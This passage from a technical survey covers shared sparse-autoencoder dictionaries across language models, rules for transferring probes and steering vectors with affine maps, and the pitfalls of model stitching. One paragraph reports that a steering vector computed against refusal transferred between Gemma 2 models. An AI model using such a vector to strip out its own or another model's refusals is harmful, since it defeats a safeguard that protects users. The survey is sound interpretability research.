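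The researchers tested this by leaving each of the four models out of training in turn and attaching it afterwards. On average, the shared dictionary explained 97.9 per cent as much of the attached model's variance as the model's own dictionary did, and the model's features correlated with those of the other models as strongly as if it had been included from the start. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use a different form of attention. Without training in choosing features alone, that model reached only about 43 per cent of the variance explained by its own dictionary, compared with about 97 per cent with that training.

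An older idea is to connect new models to a concept atlas, a fixed collection of features that people have already labelled. Puri and colleagues proposed in 2025 to align the new model's representations with those of a model already in the atlas. Wu and Che proposed in 2026 to fit only a new decoder. The SharedSAE researchers tested both approaches on their own dictionary, trained without Gemma. Alignment reached 69 per cent of the variance explained by Gemma's own dictionary, fitting only a new decoder reached 80 per cent, and fitting both a new encoder and a new decoder reached 98 per cent.

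### A shared space with one adapter per model

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, August 2026) first builds a shared space, then trains a dictionary on it. Each model has one linear adapter into a 3,072-dimensional space and another out of it, and all models use the same small networks on the shared side of the adapters. As with relative representations, no pair of models needs its own map. Training rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models, and a further term pulls together different models' vectors for the same text. Adding a model later requires training only its two adapters, with everything else frozen, so that its vectors land near the average of the original models' vectors.

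Kim and colleagues trained a shared space on four models and then attached a fifth, OLMo-2-7B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the shared vectors of the first four, without labels showing which model each vector came from. Any two models had about 24 of their 32 most active features in common. This is an overlap of about 0.6, measured as shared features divided by all distinct features, compared with about 0.001 for random sets. Pairs that included OLMo overlapped just as much.

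Nine probes trained on the first four models also worked on OLMo without changes, with an average AUC of 0.959, compared with 0.966 on the original models. The bias probe scored only 0.853 on OLMo but at least 0.956 on each of the original four, so the drop would have been larger than average for a specification that depended on bias.

These results apply to models that were already easy to align. Kim and colleagues first fitted a linear map from each candidate model to Llama-3.2-3B and kept only the models whose map usually identified the matching text among 4,096 texts. The models they kept scored at least 90 per cent, and those they rejected scored at most 5 per cent.

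### How much agreement the training creates

All these methods encourage models to share features, so they create some of the sharing they measure. In a crosscoder, each feature has a single activation for both models, so it can't be active in one and inactive in the other. In the adapter interface, training makes the models' vectors more similar before they reach the dictionary, and similar vectors activate similar features. The effect is clearest in SPARC, where the median correlation was 0.937 when features were selected jointly across models (higher than SharedSAE's 0.901) but fell to zero when they were selected separately for each model.

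SharedSAE measured part of the effect by switching off the loss for reconstructing one model from another. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, this lowered the median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698. Of a feature's 50 strongest activations, the number that fell on the same text in all four models dropped from 20 to 10. Even without this loss, training encouraged the models to agree, because it still selected features jointly across the models.

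Selecting features separately for each model removes the agreement that joint selection forces during measurement, but the encoders have still learned to agree. Testing on new text addresses a separate concern, that the encoders only memorised which features to activate on the training text. On Wikipedia, which was not used to train the dictionary, the median correlation was 0.72, slightly below the 0.785 on the original kind of text.

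Attaching a new model to a frozen dictionary is a stronger test, because the new model had no influence on which features the dictionary contains. Its encoder learns from the other models' feature selections, but it is only an affine map followed by ReLU and a step that keeps only the largest values. Each feature is in effect a probe on the new model. Training adjusts the probe but leaves the model unchanged, so a feature that works on new text reads something the model already represents.

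Forced sharing could also hide real differences by merging concepts that belong to only one model into shared features. The researchers looked for features that only one model seemed to use and examined the 66 least correlated, without further selection. Of these, 41 also responded in other models, and 24 responded in one model alone. The researchers also planted 512 known concepts in artificial data for three simulated models. The shared dictionary recovered these concepts just as well as separate dictionaries that were matched afterwards.

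None of this shows that the models use a feature in the same way. SharedSAE's training doesn't reward similar meanings or effects, so tests of meaning and effect are more independent of the training. Labels written separately for each model, based on its strongest activations, described the same concept for 88 of 90 features, but the researchers had drawn most of the candidates from features that already correlated well. Only 15 of the 90 concerned abstract topics or patterns of discourse, the kind of concept a goal is most likely to involve.

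The effects agreed much less. When the researchers added a feature's direction to each model and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most, the median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. This understates the agreement, because one model may promote an English word and another its Chinese equivalent. In a steering test with 12 features, some features for broad topics, such as geological strata, moved all four models' text towards the topic. Features that detected particular tokens, such as the names of months, did not do so at any strength.

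## Moving probes, steering vectors and dictionaries between language models

A shared dictionary covers only the models it was trained on. Most existing probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders were built for a single model, and rebuilding them for a new one takes labelled examples or a lot of computation. An affine map between the two models' representations can transfer them instead, provided each one is mapped in the right direction.

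### The two transfer rules

Suppose a steering vector δ and a probe with weights w belong to network A, and someone wants to use them in network B. Fit one affine map in each direction, where h_A and h_B represent the same input:

h_B ≈ Mh_A + p
h_A ≈ Nh_B + q

A steering vector is a displacement, the difference between a state after steering and the same state before it. To find the matching displacement in B, map both states and subtract:

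(M(h_A + δ) + p) − (Mh_A + p) = Mδ

The offset p cancels, so the steering vector becomes Mδ.

Moving a probe from model A to model B requires the reverse map, which takes B's representation b to Nb + q in A's coordinates. Applying the probe after this map, as in the composition U∘T, changes its weights from w to Nᵀw and adds a constant, w·q, to its score. A specification transforms the same way because it also maps states to values.

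For example, let M double the first coordinate and halve the second, with no offsets, and let N be its inverse. In A, the probe (1, 1) gives the state (3, 1) a score of 4. M maps this state to (6, 1/2) in B.

- The correct rule gives the probe (1/2, 2), and the score is 3 + 1 = 4.
- Pushing the probe forward through M gives (2, 1/2), and the score is 12 + 0.25 = 12.25.

The wrong probe also changes the order of the states, so rescaling its scores would not fix the mistake. The state (1, 4) scores 5 in A, higher than the first state, and becomes (2, 2) in B. Both probes give it a score of 5 there, but the wrong probe gives the first state a higher score, so a specification moved this way would reverse the preference between the two states.

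The two rules agree for rotations, such as those Murphy and Brostow used for steering. If the two maps undo each other exactly, the rules also preserve the effect of a steering vector on a probe's score, since (Nᵀw)·(Mδ) = w·(NMδ) = w·δ. Maps between networks of different widths have no exact inverse, so researchers fit N separately or train both maps together.

A sparse autoencoder needs both rules. Its encoder E is a stack of probes, and the columns of its decoder D are displacements. With the encoder and decoder offsets b and c, the transferred autoencoder is

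z = σ(ENh_B + Eq + b)
ĥ_B = MDz + Mc + p

### A hypothesis about models trained on the same data

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that if two models share a tokenizer and were trained on the same data, an affine map can approximately convert representations at some layer of one into those at some layer of the other. In their account, each model projects a universal space of features into its own smaller space, model A through P_A and model B through P_B. If both models activate the same features equally strongly, the map from A to B is M = P_B P_A⁺, where P_A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P_A. M lifts A's representation into the universal space, without restoring anything that P_A discarded, and then projects the result into B's space.

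Their main evidence comes from the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They computed a steering vector against refusal as the difference between a model's average representations of harmless and harmful requests. A vector transferred from either model to the other had the same effect as one computed in the model they were steering. On a set of multiple-choice tests of behaviour, transferred vectors also changed the larger model's answers in similar ways to vectors computed in that model.

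Bello and colleagues map a steering vector v to Mv + p, which conflicts with the rule above because it includes the offset p. Every transferred vector then contains the same extra component p, whatever concept it represents, and reversing v does not reverse the result. The successful transfers suggest that p did little harm in these cases, but that may not be true of others.

Bello and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They fitted a linear map between the decoder directions of separately trained dictionaries for the two models and report an error of about 114. Each dictionary has 16,384 features. If every direction has length one, as is usual, the matrix of directions has a norm of √16,384 = 128, so the map left (114/128)², or 79 per cent, of the squared norm unexplained. The larger model's directions have 3,584 coordinates, and a least-squares fit from that many unrelated columns would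 leave about as much unexplained (1 − 3,584/16,384, or 78 per cent). They found much larger errors for random matrices, but that comparison means little unless the random matrices have the same norm. The fit may have failed because the two dictionaries list their features in different orders.

### Paired maps within a model family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained the two maps together. They used pairs of models from the same family, a small model A and a larger model B. With T↑ for the map from A to B and T↓ for the map back, they minimised

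‖T↑(h_A) − h_B‖² + ‖T↓(h_B) − h_A‖² + α‖T↓(T↑(h_A)) − h_A‖² + α‖T↑(T↓(h_B)) − h_B‖²

The first two terms are direct matching, and the last two are an inversion penalty, which encourages the maps to undo each other. No term measures how well the models predict text. The table shows the next-token loss in nats when computation starts in one model and finishes in another.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small → large | Large → small | Small → large → small | Large → small → large |
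|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium had a loss of 3.08, which is almost exactly the small model's own loss and worse than the medium model's 2.77. The stitched model therefore gained nothing from the larger model's later layers. The other five one-way stitches were clearly worse than both of the models they joined.

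The round-trip results look much better, but they are a weaker test. T↑ could scramble the small model's representation in any reversible way, and the loss would still be low as long as T↓ unscrambled it. The one-way results matter more for a specification, because it is applied to the translated representation itself.

Transferred dictionaries worked poorly at first. GPT-2 small's dictionary left 11 per cent of the variance unexplained in its own model and 39 per cent in GPT-2 medium. The unexplained share rose from 17 to 52 per cent for the Pythia pair and from 21 to 42 per cent for the Gemma pair. One reason is that the transferred directions span no more dimensions than the smaller model has, so in the larger Gemma they can cover at most 2,304 of 3,584 dimensions.

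Transferred dictionaries were still a good starting point for further training. Chen and colleagues found that in Pythia-160M, a dictionary that started from a transferred one reached about 90 per cent explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than one that started from random weights, even including the computation for the maps. This reduces total computation only if the small model's dictionary already exists, because training that dictionary took about 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations and starting from it saves at most 6 × 10¹⁶ when training the larger one.

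Chen and colleagues also moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M on eight classification tasks. Probes that read the whole representation were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Probes that read only a few dictionary features beat probes that read randomly chosen features on most tasks, but transferred badly on tasks about programming code and identifying a text's language. Retraining these probes on the same transferred features recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, because the features had kept the information but the old probe weights no longer fit them.

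### Steering that works for some languages

Chen and colleagues used steering vectors to try to make the two Gemma models answer English prompts in another language. They computed each vector as the difference between a model's average representations of text in the target language and in English, then transferred it without the offset. The table shows the percentage of answers in the target language, which was never above 1 per cent without steering.

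| Target language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Average of all 20 languages | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

The same pair of maps transferred the German steering vector almost perfectly but the Czech one hardly at all. Averages across languages hide this difference, and the ratio of transferred to native performance can also be misleading. For example, in French, the smaller model's vector worked far better than the larger model's own, which failed for reasons unrelated to the transfer.

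Languages that are more common in web text tended to transfer better. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on OpenWebText, a mostly English collection, so the training data may have contained too little Czech. The two models may also represent rarer languages differently, which would explain the correlation equally well.

Vectors for formatting instructions in the chat versions of the models transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the maps were fitted on web text, which lacks the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

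To see which features transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, changing their content but keeping their structure. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed features that were active in every version as structural, such as one for the last comma in a list, and the rest as semantic. For each feature, they multiplied its activation by how much its direction favoured the actual next token, then correlated this product between the original and receiving models.

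Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic features varied more, with some transferring very well and others very badly. Most goals concern content, such as whether someone is injured, so specifying them would usually depend on the less predictable semantic features. Even a feature that transfers faithfully can have unexpected effects. One that switched off an attention head in GPT-2 small did the same in GPT-2 medium, but there it also switched attention on.

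### Probes and steering vectors across three families

Chen and colleagues tested steering vectors on different pairs of models from the ones they used for probes, so their results cannot show which transfers better. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) transfers both probes and steering vectors among Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. These models come from different families and have different tokenizers, so the paper compares only the representations of each text's last token.

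Even within one model, the best probe for a concept is usually not the best steering vector. Suppose true and false statements differ by (2, 1) on average, and within each group the statements have a variance of 8 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The average difference points mainly along the noisy first axis. A probe separates the groups better if it divides each entry by the variance, which gives (0.25, 1). Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

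w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the average difference, Σ is the covariance within the groups, and a larger λ brings the direction closer to Δ. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had a small λ and the best steering vectors had a larger one. The best truthfulness probes steered 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as Δ.

For the transfer, Sadeghi and Becker fitted a separate affine map in each direction on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia, without any examples of the concepts. They moved the probes with Nᵀ and the average differences with M, and compared each with the receiver's own:

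probe ratio = (AUC of moved probe − 0.5) / (AUC of own probe − 0.5)
steering ratio = effect of moved vector / effect of own vector

They compared steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Six ordered pairs of models and two concepts gave twelve comparisons. The moved probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the receiver's above-chance performance, and the moved steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of its steering effect. The probes kept the larger share in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

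However, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the rules that Sadeghi and Becker had set before the experiments. They counted a ratio of at least 0.8 as strong sharing and one below 0.5 as weak. Only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma combined strong sharing for the probe with weak sharing for steering. Sentiment transferred strongly from Llama and Gemma to Qwen, both as a probe and as a steering vector. In most of the other cases, the steering ratio fell between the two thresholds. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the advantage of probes as a tendency in these three models.

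They also give several reasons for caution:

- The two ratios measure different quantities, and AUC changes little near its maximum. A probe with an AUC of 0.97 could lose a third of the separation between the groups and still keep about 85 per cent of its above-chance AUC. Measured by separation, the moved probes kept 65 to 79 per cent, and their ratio was higher in nine of the twelve cases.
- The maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance on new neutral texts but only 13 to 47 per cent on the concept texts. Some of the lost steering may be the fault of the maps.
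- Three models supplied all twelve comparisons, so the comparisons are not independent. Gemma's unusual average differences, for example, affect every pair that includes Gemma.

The controls show that the choice of rule matters in practice. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes with M, as if they were steering vectors, the four probes moved into Gemma kept between −10 and 17 per cent of their above-chance performance (a negative figure means worse than chance). Probes moved into other models kept 62 to 87 per cent. Steering vectors moved with Nᵀ had a weaker effect than those moved with the correct rule in all twelve cases. A rotation, for which the two rules give the same result, moved probes about as well as the correct rule in ten of the twelve cases.

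The angle between a moved vector and the receiving model's own vector was a poor predictor of how strongly the moved vector steered. Two sentiment vectors moved into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own sentiment vector, but steered about 70 per cent as strongly as it did. Much of Gemma's own vector lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

The probe results are encouraging for a specification, which only has to be read correctly. But AUC depends only on how a probe ranks the examples, so it does not show whether a rule with a fixed threshold would still work. Some concepts also depend on the model. Sadeghi and Becker tested a third concept, whether a model could find the correct answer to a question in six attempts. Probes kept 89 to 96 per cent of their performance and steering vectors 30 to 79 per cent, but the sets of questions that different models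 failed to answer overlapped only moderately (kappa between 0.56 and 0.65).

### Stitching models from different families

When only a single direction is moved between models, the receiving model still does all its own computation. *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, Tedeschini's master's thesis at the University of Bologna, instead moved whole representations between models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The stitching layer consisted of the encoder from the source model's sparse autoencoder, a linear layer, and the decoder from the receiving model's sparse autoencoder. Tedeschini trained it by task loss matching, with next-token prediction as the task.

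The main obstacle was that the models used different tokenizers, so Tedeschini kept only sequences of 32 tokens that both tokenizers split in the same way. The table shows results for the version in which all three parts of the stitching layer were trained together. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, and MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. Guessing gives 25 per cent on both.

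| Source → receiver | Loss, receiver alone | Loss, stitched | HellaSwag, receiver alone | HellaSwag, stitched | MMLU, receiver alone | MMLU, stitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-3B | 2.23 | 3.23 | 70.8% | 66.0% | 63.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B → Gemma-2-2B | 2.42 | 3.14 | 54.1% | 38.8% | 51.6% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma-2-2B | 2.42 | 3.23 | 54.1% | 35.2% | 51.6% | 19.4% |

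The stitched models' losses were 30 to 45 per cent higher than those of the receiving models alone. Tedeschini compares this increase to the results of Chen and colleagues within one model family. The gap is larger in perplexity, which was about 25 for the stitch into Qwen and 9 for Qwen alone. On text that the two tokenizers split differently, the loss of each of these stitched models rose above 10.

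The stitches from Llama and Qwen into Gemma had similar losses, but the Llama stitch scored 56 per cent on MMLU and the Qwen stitch did worse than guessing. The Qwen stitch stayed near or below chance in every version that Tedeschini tried, and the thesis does not establish why. The Llama stitch's score fell to 28 per cent when Tedeschini trained the autoencoders first and then only the linear layer between them, although the loss rose only from 3.14 to 3.27.

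In another version, caused by a configuration error, Tedeschini trained the receiver to produce token numbers from the source's vocabulary. The same number usually stands for different text in the two vocabularies, so the stitching layer had to make the receiver produce outputs that its own tokenizer would decode as nonsense. Llama stitched into Qwen still scored 51 per cent on MMLU this way. When Tedeschini plotted the receiver's internal states, those produced by stitching formed separate clusters from its ordinary states for the same tokens. There is no reason to expect a probe built for the ordinary states to work on the stitched ones, even if the stitched model answers well.

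### Maps outside the inputs used to fit them

Two experiments by Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, show how much a map depends on the inputs used to fit it. Both used input embeddings, the vectors a language model first assigns to its tokens. In the first experiment, they replaced Gemma-3-4B's vectors for 82,663 tokens with vectors mapped from Qwen3-4B, after fitting the map by least squares on 80 per cent of those tokens. Once they had rescaled the mapped vectors to the usual length of Gemma's, the model scored 77.5 per cent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, compared with 78.7 per cent with its original vectors.

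A rotation failed the same test. On tokens left out of the fit, the rotated vector was closest to the correct Gemma vector 97.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as with least squares. But with the rotated vectors the model scored only 53.9 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

In the second experiment, Kielian and colleagues trained an adapter that feeds speech into one language model, then used a linear map to pass the adapter's output to a second model that had never received speech. When they fitted the map on the adapter's own output, the second model transcribed clear speech with 3.2 per cent of words wrong in the best case. Maps fitted on vocabulary or text failed in all 113 configurations, even when they had worked almost perfectly on text. With these maps, at least half the words were wrong in practically every one of 628,167 transcriptions.

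A map fitted on one speech adapter's output also usually failed on another's, but a single map fitted on both worked for both. A linear map could therefore handle both kinds of input, and the separate maps failed only because their fitting data was too narrow. A map that carries a specification about rare emergencies to a new model should likewise be fitted and tested on data that includes emergencies.

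## Successful stitching between networks that use different information

Good performance in a stitched network does not necessarily mean that the source supplies the information the receiver normally uses. Bansal and colleagues made roughly this inference, but they had joined corresponding layers of networks that mostly shared a task. Later experiments joined layers and networks that should have had little in common, and many of those stitches also worked.

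### Late layers stitched into early ones

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small residual networks, with 10 to 18 layers each, on CIFAR-10. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining every block of the source to every block of the receiver and resizing the image grid where necessary. Stitching a source layer to any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier gave accuracy close to 90 per cent, although they had expected this only for layers at about the same depth. Joins from an early layer to a much later one worked less well. Untrained networks gave low accuracy at almost every join, so the stitching layer was not simply learning the task by itself.

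The result was surprising because most researchers assume that a classifier discards detail as it processes an image. A late layer of the source should therefore lack the detail that an early layer of the receiver normally gets. Hernandez and colleagues suggest two explanations. The source layer may still hold all the information needed, either because it keeps more detail than people assume or because the stitch only has to transfer the class. Alternatively, under what they call the hacking hypothesis, the stitching layer may produce vectors that are unlike any the receiver normally computes but still lead to the right label.

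To test it, they measured the distance between the stitching layer's output and the receiver's own representation, then did the same for a second layer trained by direct matching. The ordinary stitch was usually further away, but the difference was neither large nor consistent enough to settle the question.

### Colour, noise and bird song

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, controlled what each network could learn by placing handwritten digits on backgrounds in ten colours. In one set of images, each digit had its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1, so either cue was enough to determine the label. The receiver, a ResNet-18, had learned from digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, where only the shape predicted the label. One source had learned to identify the background colour and ignore a random digit drawn over it.

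Smith and colleagues trained and tested the stitching layer on the images with matching colours. The receiver alone scored 97.8 per cent. Joining the colour-trained source to it just before the first residual block raised accuracy to 99.9 per cent, and the stitched network also beat the receiver at every later cut. A source trained only on plain patches of colour did equally well at the first cut. By the usual standard, networks that rely on colour are therefore fully compatible with networks that rely on shape.

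Stitching also gave contradictory results about which representation was better. Joining the colour-patch source to the digit receiver raised accuracy from 97.8 to 99.9 per cent, and reversing the roles raised it from 68.6 to 98.5 per cent. If these gains indicated a better representation, each network's representation would have to be better than the other's. Even the digit network stitched to itself improved to 99.5 per cent, so some of the improvement came from the stitching layer.

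A colour-trained network might still pass on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images. They used a new receiver that had learned to classify greyscale digits with 99.0 per cent accuracy, and they trained and tested the stitch on plain colour patches, with one digit label for each colour. The stitched network reached 100 per cent accuracy at every cut, even with an untrained source. The one-point difference from the receiver's original accuracy means little, because naming a plain colour is easier than reading handwriting. But the result shows that a receiver trained to recognise digits can output the expected labels when no image contains a digit.

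The next experiment used no source network. Smith and colleagues drew ten random vectors, one for each class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. They fed these copies directly into the stitching layer, which again matched the performance of its receiver.

They repeated the tests with ResNet-50, a larger network. One version was trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose altered textures make a network rely more on shape. Another was trained to recognise ten birds from spectrograms of their songs. The table shows percentage accuracy on the source's task. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except for the Stylized receiver, which did better on ordinary photographs.

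| Source → receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before final classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| Ten ImageNet classes → bird song | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Noise in 1,000 clusters → ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

The paper's text describes the bird-song experiment in the opposite direction, from bird song into ImageNet, but the accuracies it reports fit the direction shown here. The bird-song stitch beat its baseline only at the last cut, and the stitch from Stylized to ImageNet did not beat its baseline at any cut. So not every pair of networks can be stitched successfully, at least with the training that Smith and colleagues used.

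### Why separable classes are enough

Smith and colleagues attribute the successes to clustering. If the source separates the classes, no matter what information it uses to do so, the stitching layer only has to map each class to a region that the receiver already gives the desired label.

For example, suppose a source represents red patches as (1, 0) and green ones as (0, 1), and a receiver represents a typical 0 as (5, 2) and a typical 1 as (−3, 4). The matrix with columns (5, 2) and (−3, 4) sends red to the receiver's 0 and green to its 1. Swapping the columns gives an equally simple map that reverses the labels. Ten well-separated classes can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, and the training labels determine which pairing the stitch learns.

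Smith and colleagues showed this by stitching a digit classifier to itself with every label shifted by one, so that the correct answer for an image of a 7 was 8. Accuracy stayed high at late cuts but dropped at early ones. When they tried every possible shift on one network, all the non-zero shifts gave similar results.

At the last cut, the receiver places almost no restriction on the stitch. All that remains of the receiver is a matrix W with one row for each class. Suppose V is any linear classifier on the source's representation. If the rows of W are linearly independent, then the stitching layer S = W⁺V gives

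WS = WW⁺V = V

The stitched network can therefore compute any linear classifier of the source's features, whatever task the receiver originally learned. The 88.4 per cent in the bird-song experiment mainly shows that an ImageNet network's final features separate ten ImageNet classes. At earlier cuts, the receiver's remaining layers restrict the stitch more, and a 1×1 convolution can represent fewer mappings than a full matrix. This may be why stitching failed for the noise clusters at the first two blocks, although Smith and colleagues say that longer training might have helped.

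To check the explanation, they widened the noise clusters, which made them harder to separate. With a receiver trained on digits, the stitched network's accuracy fell from 99.7 per cent at a noise level of 0.5 to 96.0 per cent at 1.0. Changing the noise could therefore put the stitched network above or below the receiver's own accuracy of 98 per cent, although none of the inputs contained information about digits.

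The danger for a specification is that the receiver's features no longer describe the situation. Suppose U is a probe that detects whether a digit contains a closed loop, as 0 and 8 do. After the colour-patch stitch, U might wrongly detect a loop in a plain red patch, because the stitch maps red patches to the region for 0. The stitched network's perfect accuracy would not reveal this error.

### Activations the receiver never produces

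Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found evidence for the hacking hypothesis. They first ran a basic check of whether a similarity measure rates each layer of a network as most similar to itself. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and stitched every block to every other block within each network. They also tested whether each measure could identify the corresponding block in a separately trained copy. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each measure picked the right block. Random guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time for ResNet-18, which has eight blocks, and 8.3 per cent for the transformer, which has twelve.

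| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Separate copies, ResNet-18 | Separate copies, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching, accuracy | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, distance | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |

A layer can fail this check by a tiny margin, since many task-loss stitches were about as accurate as the original network. The failures therefore show that stitched accuracy often does not distinguish between layers, not that a distant layer resembles a given layer more than that layer resembles itself. Training also contributed to the failures. Every stitch started from the direct matching solution, which is the identity map when a layer is joined to itself, so task loss matching moved these stitches away from a perfect translation.

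To see where it went, Balogh and Jelasity built a detector for out-of-distribution activations, meaning activations unlike those a layer normally produces:

1. Record the activations of one receiver layer on CIFAR-10 images, and train a separate network to predict the images' classes from them.
2. Fine-tune this network on the same layer's activations for unrelated images, so that it gives ordinary and unusual activations different energy scores. The energy is −log Σ exp(uₖ), where uₖ is the network's logit for class k.
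3. Calculate the energies of the stitching layer's outputs on CIFAR-10 images, and measure how well they can be told apart from those of the receiver's own activations.

Logits of (10, 0, 0) give an energy of about −10, and logits of (1, 1, 1) give about −2.1, so a confident prediction has a lower energy. Balogh and Jelasity report the separation in the last step as an AUC, where 0.5 means the detector separates stitched activations from ordinary ones no better than chance.

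With task loss matching, the AUC was close to 1 for many pairs of layers, even when the stitched network was highly accurate. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts in another copy. Some stitches produced out-of-distribution activations even though they joined a layer to itself and began as the identity. With direct matching, activations looked out of distribution only when accuracy was low.

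These results support Hernandez and colleagues' second explanation but do not exclude the first. A late layer could contain all the class information and still pass it on in an unusual form. The form matters for a specification, as in Tedeschini's stitched language models, because a probe fitted to the receiver's ordinary activations may not work on unusual ones.

Balogh and Jelasity still think task loss matching is useful for showing that two networks are not similar, in cases where even this permissive method fails to connect them. Smith and colleagues disagree, because a stitch may fail even though a suitable map exists, if training does not find it. This happened in the runs that got stuck for Csiszárik and colleagues. A failure is stronger evidence that the networks differ if it recurs when training begins from many starting points.

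### Keeping to the original setting

The experiments with colour patches, noise, shifted labels and bird song differ from Bansal and colleagues' setting because they train the stitch on a task the receiver never learned. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say they introduced it to ensure that the source could not pass on information about the receiver's task. A reasonable objection is that these cases do not show how often stitching gives misleading results when two networks share a task.

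The reply does not answer the first experiment, where colour always matched the digit, so both networks could do the task using different cues. Real data can contain similar coincidences. If every injured animal in a collection of photographs wears a bandage, a new network might detect bandages while the old one detects wounds. A stitch between them could work perfectly on these photographs and fail on the first injured animal without a bandage. Testing on images that break the coincidence would reveal the problem, but the researcher has to suspect the coincidence first.

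Untrained sources provide another check. In the colour experiments, they too outperformed the digit receiver, which suggests that the task was too easy to reveal much about the source. But a source can beat an untrained network and still rely on the wrong cue, as the colour-trained sources did on the images with matching colours.

Mai and colleagues argue that their self-stitched controls address the concerns of Smith and colleagues. The controls show that the layer's extra capacity does not explain the gains, but they do not show that the two networks use the same information. If a stitched network beats both controls, the two networks probably contribute different information, as Mai and colleagues conclude. They also start from final feature matching to reduce the risk of out-of-distribution activations. This may help, but Balogh and Jelasity's stitches started from a direct match and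 still moved away from it.

### Other training objectives

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching. It passes the self-identity check and usually avoids out-of-distribution activations when it succeeds. When they removed dimensions from a representation, the accuracy of direct matching also fell along with that of a linear classifier, with average rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across two architectures and three datasets. However, direct matching passes the self-identity check easily, because the identity map has no error when a layer is matched to itself. Using its accuracy to identify corresponding blocks in separate transformers worked little better than chance.

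Direct matching also depends on correct pairs. Smith and colleagues joined an encoder trained on images of clothing to a decoder trained on digits. They paired the two sets of representations to make the total distance small, and trained the stitch to match each pair. Given a picture of clothing, the combined network produced something that looked like a handwritten digit but had nothing to do with the input.

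Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed an objective between direct matching and output matching in 2025, called functional latent alignment. It compares the stitched network with the receiver at every chosen layer from the cut to the last one before the classifier:

minimise over S: the average over x of Σ Cₗ ‖Gₗ(S(s(x))) − rₗ(x)‖ / ‖rₗ(x)‖

Here rₗ(x) is the receiver's own representation at layer l, and Gₗ is the part of the receiver between the cut and that layer. The weights Cₗ sum to 1 and are equal by default. Dividing by the length of rₗ(x) stops layers with large activations from dominating. Direct matching uses only the first of these layers, and the final feature matching of Mai and colleagues uses only the last.

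This objective uses no labels, and it penalises a stitch that reaches the right answer through unusual activations in the receiver. But it does not solve the problem of networks using different cues. In the 2026 version of their paper, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a source on CIFAR-10 images with a few added pixels whose colour revealed the class. On ordinary images, this source was barely better than chance. They then used images with the added pixels to stitch it to a receiver trained on ordinary images. At deep cuts, the stitched network agreed closely with the receiver under all the objectives, including direct matching and functional latent alignment.

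Every objective compares the networks on the same images, in which the pixels and the objects always occur together. A map from "green pixel" to the receiver's representation of a cat therefore has little error at any layer.

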